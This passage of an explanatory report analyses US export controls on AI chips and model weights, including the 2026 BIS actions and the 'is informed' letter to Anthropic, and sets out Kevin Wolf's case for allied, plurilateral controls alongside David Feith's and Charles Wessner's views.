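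Baker McKenzie's answer was more useful, particularly to a seller with a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore. But Morrison Foerster was right that BIS had left the matter open, because a press release does not amend a regulation. 4E091 remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, on November 19, 2025 to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule". Until BIS acted formally, companies had to judge how much risk to take.

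The question about Chinese-owned buyers took a year to settle. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten the main license requirement for advanced chips to cover every country, but BIS was ignoring the new version, so some confusion was understandable. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force. Miller & Chevalier (2026) described this as a reminder that the older requirements had never gone away.

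Others saw it as closing a loophole. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese firms had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, but Trump administration officials disputed that a loophole had existed. Eighteen months is too long, since BIS had released the AI Diffusion Rule less than 17 months earlier. The officials seem to have been right about the law, and Baker McKenzie had said much the same in 2025, but this doesn't establish whether sellers had complied.

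### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, just after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign person could have access to the models. Readers of 4E091 would not have expected the government to restrict exports of AI models in this way.

The letter had two legal bases, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a Cyber Security News article. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which provides for such letters when there is a risk of military-intelligence use. In *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Kim (2026), citing Reuters, reports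 that the department was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. But the license requirement applied to foreigners of every nationality.

4E091 was still formally in the regulations at this point, but the letter was far stricter. Under 4E091, Anthropic's foreign employees could have worked on a controlled model without a license, and customers abroad could have used it over the internet. The letter restricted both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, including Americans, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

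The department later authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. Lutnick then withdrew the whole requirement in a letter dated June 30, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. The controls had lasted 18 days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

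In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler about the episode. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. This makes a letter much faster to issue than a regulation, and it also lets one department take a product off the market worldwide without anyone else checking its reasoning.

### The rule of November 2026

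The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule that also restricted data centers with Chinese customers and added license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Following an executive order, the rule also uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

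The data center control reverses part of an old BIS position. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Kuala Lumpur that it could not have imported. The May 2025 policy statement had discouraged this only where the seller knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The amount of computing power alone now triggers the requirement, whatever the customer uses it for, unless the exemption for commercial recommender systems applies.

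The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review license applications case by case. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they "face future export restrictions".

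BIS also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Wiley thinks export controls did not previously prevent data centers from serving these customers remotely. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions therefore have a reason to comment on the rule before the January 19, 2027 deadline.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, the Commerce Secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered all five countries, but with quotas, so buyers would have known roughly how much they could expect.

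According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survive. One is a license exception that lets private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau receive advanced chips to develop, manufacture or store such products. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, which it had never enforced. The EAR no longer have a classification written for weights, but the general end-use controls can still apply to them, and the Commerce Department can still send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Akin may have analyzed the 2026 measures for subscribers to OverRuled, but its free tracker entries on the AI Diffusion Rule describe a control that no longer exists.

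## What Kevin Wolf argues export controls should do

Kevin Wolf has written under his own name about whether the chip controls would work and whether allies would copy them, two questions that Akin's 2022 alert did not address. His position has changed little since 2019. He argues that the United States should decide exactly what a control is for, then persuade the other countries that make the goods to impose it too. He thinks controls imposed by one country usually fail in the end, but he supported the 2022 chip controls, which the United States had imposed alone.

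### Before the chip controls

In June 2019 the Senate Banking Committee asked Wolf how best to keep sensitive technology from China. He said export control policy needed "certainty, clarity and multilateralism", according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Testifies Before Senate Committee on Assessing Controls on Technology* (2019). Otherwise, he argued, it could harm American industry without making the country safer. He also asked Congress to give BIS more support and to check that it was following the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law he had publicly backed.

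According to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted in Export Compliance Daily on US Export Controls Strategies* (2021), Wolf said at an Akin webinar in April 2021 that the United States should first identify its new security concerns, such as human rights violations or China's merging of civilian and military industry. It should then find the main countries that produce the key goods, convince them of the threat and get them to change their laws. It should "proceed to set a series of unilateral controls" only after that. Wolf advocates multilateral controls, so by "unilateral" he probably meant that each government would impose the same control under its own law.

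Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) distinguish "multilateral" from "plurilateral" controls in *Public Comments of Kevin Wolf, Emily Kilcrease, and Jasper Helder*, a comment to US and EU officials that Akin's blog carried in January 2022. A control is multilateral if one of the four international export control regimes has agreed to it, and plurilateral if several countries agree on it outside those regimes, each using its own legal powers. Most of Wolf's later proposals are for plurilateral controls.

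Akin Gump's *Public Comments of Kevin Wolf, Emily Kilcrease, and Jasper Helder* (2022), the blog post introducing the comment, quotes only the passage on the importance of the US-EU joint statement. The comment itself is less encouraging. The European Commission cannot make member states control goods that the regimes have not listed, and changing that would require every member state to agree. A member state can act alone for reasons of "public security" or human rights, but this power rests on essentially one sentence of an EU regulation, and governments had rarely used it. The Commission began seeking wider powers in 2016, but five years later it had won only some controls on cyber-surveillance products.

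### Why Wolf thinks controls need allies

Wolf made his fullest case to the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023, in *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2023), where he applies two tests. A control is effective if it prevents the targeted buyers from getting the goods from any source, or makes it harder for them to do so. It is counterproductive if foreign competitors pick up the sales American companies lose and use the income to overtake them. He repeated both tests to a House subcommittee that May, in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (2023).

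Both tests are harder to meet for the commercial goods that Washington now wants to control, such as chips and chipmaking machines. Wolf says the United States rarely has a monopoly on a commercial technology or keeps one for long.

The existing regimes can do little about this, because governments created them to stop the spread of weapons. The broadest, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Wolf and Emily Weinstein, then a research fellow at CSET, point out in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (June 2023) that under its founding document the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A control aimed at China's chip industry does not fit that description. The regimes also work by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of the four, including Wassenaar.

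China has less influence over the regimes than Russia. Wolf's testimony mistakenly places China in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group instead. The error does not affect the argument, since Russia's veto is what blocks changes to Wassenaar.

Allies could agree on controls outside the regimes, but many lack the laws to carry them out. With few exceptions, these allies can control only goods on the regimes' lists and, where weapons of mass destruction are involved, unlisted goods and assistance. Wolf calls their systems "time capsules" built for the security problems of 1996. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most European governments had to fit their new export controls into sanctions law.

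In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments were reportedly close to restricting some of their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Wolf welcomed this but noted gaps in the deal. It apparently would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from servicing advanced Chinese factories, or create anything like the US Entity List, so Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling China goods and services that American competitors could not.

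### A fifth regime and ten standards

Wolf's long-term solution is a new regime of close allies. He and Weinstein proposed it in the spring of 2022, after the United States and more than 30 other countries had imposed coordinated controls on Russia. The title of their article, *COCOM's daughter*, refers to the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The new regime would supplement the existing four, covering weapons-related goods that Russia keeps off their lists and newer concerns such as human rights and strategic technology. The idea got some attention in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* has a section on a fifth regime among its issues for Congress.

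Creating a regime could take many years, so the 2023 paper also proposes ten standards that allied countries could adopt first. Under these standards, export control agencies should have the power to restrict unlisted goods, particular buyers and countries, and support provided by their countries' citizens, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. Countries should give the agencies enough staff, share enforcement information, reduce the burden on controlled trade with one another, and not use export controls for purely protectionist purposes. Wolf and Weinstein suggested that the United States and South Korea adopt the standards and then persuade other countries to do the same.

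Wolf cites the screening of foreign investment for security risks as a precedent. In 2018 Congress told the administration to press allies to set up systems like the American one. Eleven EU countries had such a system in 2017, and by early 2023, 25 of the 27 had one or were setting one up. This is encouraging, but allies will probably be harder to persuade on export controls, because these make a country's own companies give up customers, whereas screening lets a government turn away risky investors.

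In his testimony, Wolf answers nine objections to a new export control regime. One is that governments should reform the Wassenaar Arrangement instead, and he replies that Russia would veto it. Some foreign commentators also say their countries would do better to let American companies lose the business and take it themselves. Wolf calls this unprincipled, but he also gives a practical answer, which is that members of the regime should get easier trade with one another and better access to markets. He criticizes the Biden administration for not publicly discussing such incentives.

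His answer on Chinese retaliation is weaker. He grants that the fear is legitimate, then says that all export controls have costs and countries accept them for higher principles. In their paper, he and Weinstein add that a coalition can reduce the harm, as they say happened when China pressured Lithuania. But Feith (2026) writes in *AI and the American Dream* that even the United States, under the Trump administration, shelved a rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A smaller country that depends more on Chinese customers has at least as much reason to be cautious.

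### Support for the October 2022 rule

Two months after BIS released the first chip controls, Wolf and Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer at the Center for a New American Security, defended them in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). They concluded that the administration "made the right call by acting now," particularly if allies soon agreed to the essence of the rules. Akin publicized the article on its website (Akin Gump, 2022).

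Rasser and Wolf support unilateral U.S. controls more strongly for AI chips than for the machines that make them. Washington could apply its law to AI chips made anywhere, but its authority over chipmaking tools was more limited. The rule restricted only American machines with no foreign equivalent, and they thought Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes within months. Without Dutch and Japanese controls, Chinese factories might have been able to buy those substitutes as early as 2023.

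One argument against restricting AI chips in 2022 was that the United States should wait. The computing power needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months, so a later cutoff might hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast this reliably, especially as China hid some of its progress. Researchers might also find ways to train models with less computing power. Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, which the rules mostly allowed. According to Feith, the Biden administration restricted such remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration undid the restriction and had not replaced it by June 2026.

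Another objection was that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. Rasser and Wolf agreed that they would make Beijing want this more, but thought China lacked the tools and skills, and wrote that "China cannot will its way to autarky". They were more concerned that companies in other countries would remove American parts from their products to escape US law. They called this a "realistic concern" and said the administration had taken a calculated risk.

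In 2021 Wolf wanted Washington to persuade other governments before imposing controls, but in 2022 it imposed them first. He can defend this because he testified that a country may act alone when a threat is urgent or to avoid supporting human rights abuses. The article adds that American officials had been talking to the Dutch and Japanese since President Biden took office without reaching a deal, and that restricting American toolmakers first showed Washington was willing to bear some of the cost.

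But the exception needs a time limit, or almost any unilateral control could qualify as a first step. Rasser and Wolf said only that allied cooperation should come "soon", though they reported the commerce secretary's estimate of up to nine months. In June 2026, Feith told senators that Dutch and Japanese companies were still selling China the tools, parts and servicing it needed to expand chip production. The equipment controls therefore still fell well short of Wolf's standards.

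### Tighter controls or more investment?

David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, wants much tighter controls. He told the Senate Banking Committee that computing power was China's main weakness in AI, and cited an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. He also rejected the claim that controls drive China to succeed on its own, arguing that China had come to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries without comparable American restrictions.

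That reply shows that China wants self-sufficiency with or without controls, but it doesn't show that controls have no effect on how hard China tries. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the controls caused China to speed up its efforts. Both claims could be true. China may be trying harder because of the controls and still be far behind, much as Rasser and Wolf expected.

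Feith and Wolf disagree more about what to do if allies refuse to cooperate. Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with US controls and, if necessary, apply US law to foreign-made tools that rely on American technology. Wolf and Weinstein warn that such unilateral controls eventually fail and cause unnecessary friction with allies. Wolf had accepted the same legal method for AI chips, so he cannot object to it in principle. His concern about companies designing out American parts is a good reason to use it sparingly. But years of talks have not closed the gap between US and allied controls, and Feith's bill would at least give Washington a way to act if talks keep failing.

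Feith also cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025 (with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total computing power. He treats the smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt, since otherwise nobody would bother to smuggle chips. But Wolf's first test counts goods from any source, so by that test smuggling on this scale is also a serious failure. In 2023, Wolf had asked for far more resources to investigate distributors and resellers, and warned that new rules without good data analysis and enforcement are "wildly less effective".

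Allied controls can also let technology through. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that COCOM did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. That argument counts against Wolf's proposal for a new regime, named "COCOM's daughter." He comes closest to answering it when he says that a regime's scope will "naturally evolve" as its members work together. If that means adding more and more goods, the new regime would have the problem the article describes. It would probably work better with a short list of goods that only its members can make.

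Charles Wessner of CSIS argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the United States should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Wolf's testimony is compatible with this. It describes industrial policy as a "run faster" strategy that goes with the "keep away" strategy of export controls, and leaves industrial policy to others. Wessner's view fits less well with the 2022 article, which called for officials to persuade allies to "freeze China's capabilities in place". A delay may still be worth having, but it is a weaker reason than a freeze for asking allies to give up sales indefinitely.

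Wolf wrote all of this before the AI Diffusion Rule, the approval of H200 sales and the control on model weights, so it does not include his views on them. His tests suggest that the main question for H200s is whether Chinese buyers could get similar chips elsewhere. Feith says China cannot make such chips at scale. For model weights, the main question is whether an equally good model is free to download.

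### Wolf's clients and personal views

Wolf has an interest in this debate, both as a lawyer who advises US semiconductor companies and as a former official who helped run the system he wants to expand. At the start of his 2023 testimony, he names Akin and CSET, says his views are his own, and says he is not arguing for or against changes to the law "on behalf of another". His paper with Weinstein has a similar disclaimer. He also says in the testimony that his time in government influenced his views, but the opening disclosure does not mention that he advises chip companies.

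Parts of his argument suit such clients. An American toolmaker that cannot sell to China would like its Japanese competitor to face the same ban. A company that opposes a new control can cite the need for allied agreement as a reason to delay it. More complicated rules also bring export control lawyers more work. But Wolf also endorsed a rule that immediately cost American companies sales, and he wants allied governments to have much broader powers over trade. Readers can check his argument about foreign suppliers against what those suppliers sell, whoever his clients are.

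Wolf's personal writing overlaps somewhat with the firm's. His 2023 testimony describes the October 2022 rule in much the same terms as Akin's alert. But the proposal for a new regime and the judgment that the rule was wise belong to Wolf and his co-authors, not to Akin, and the firm's clients may not share them.
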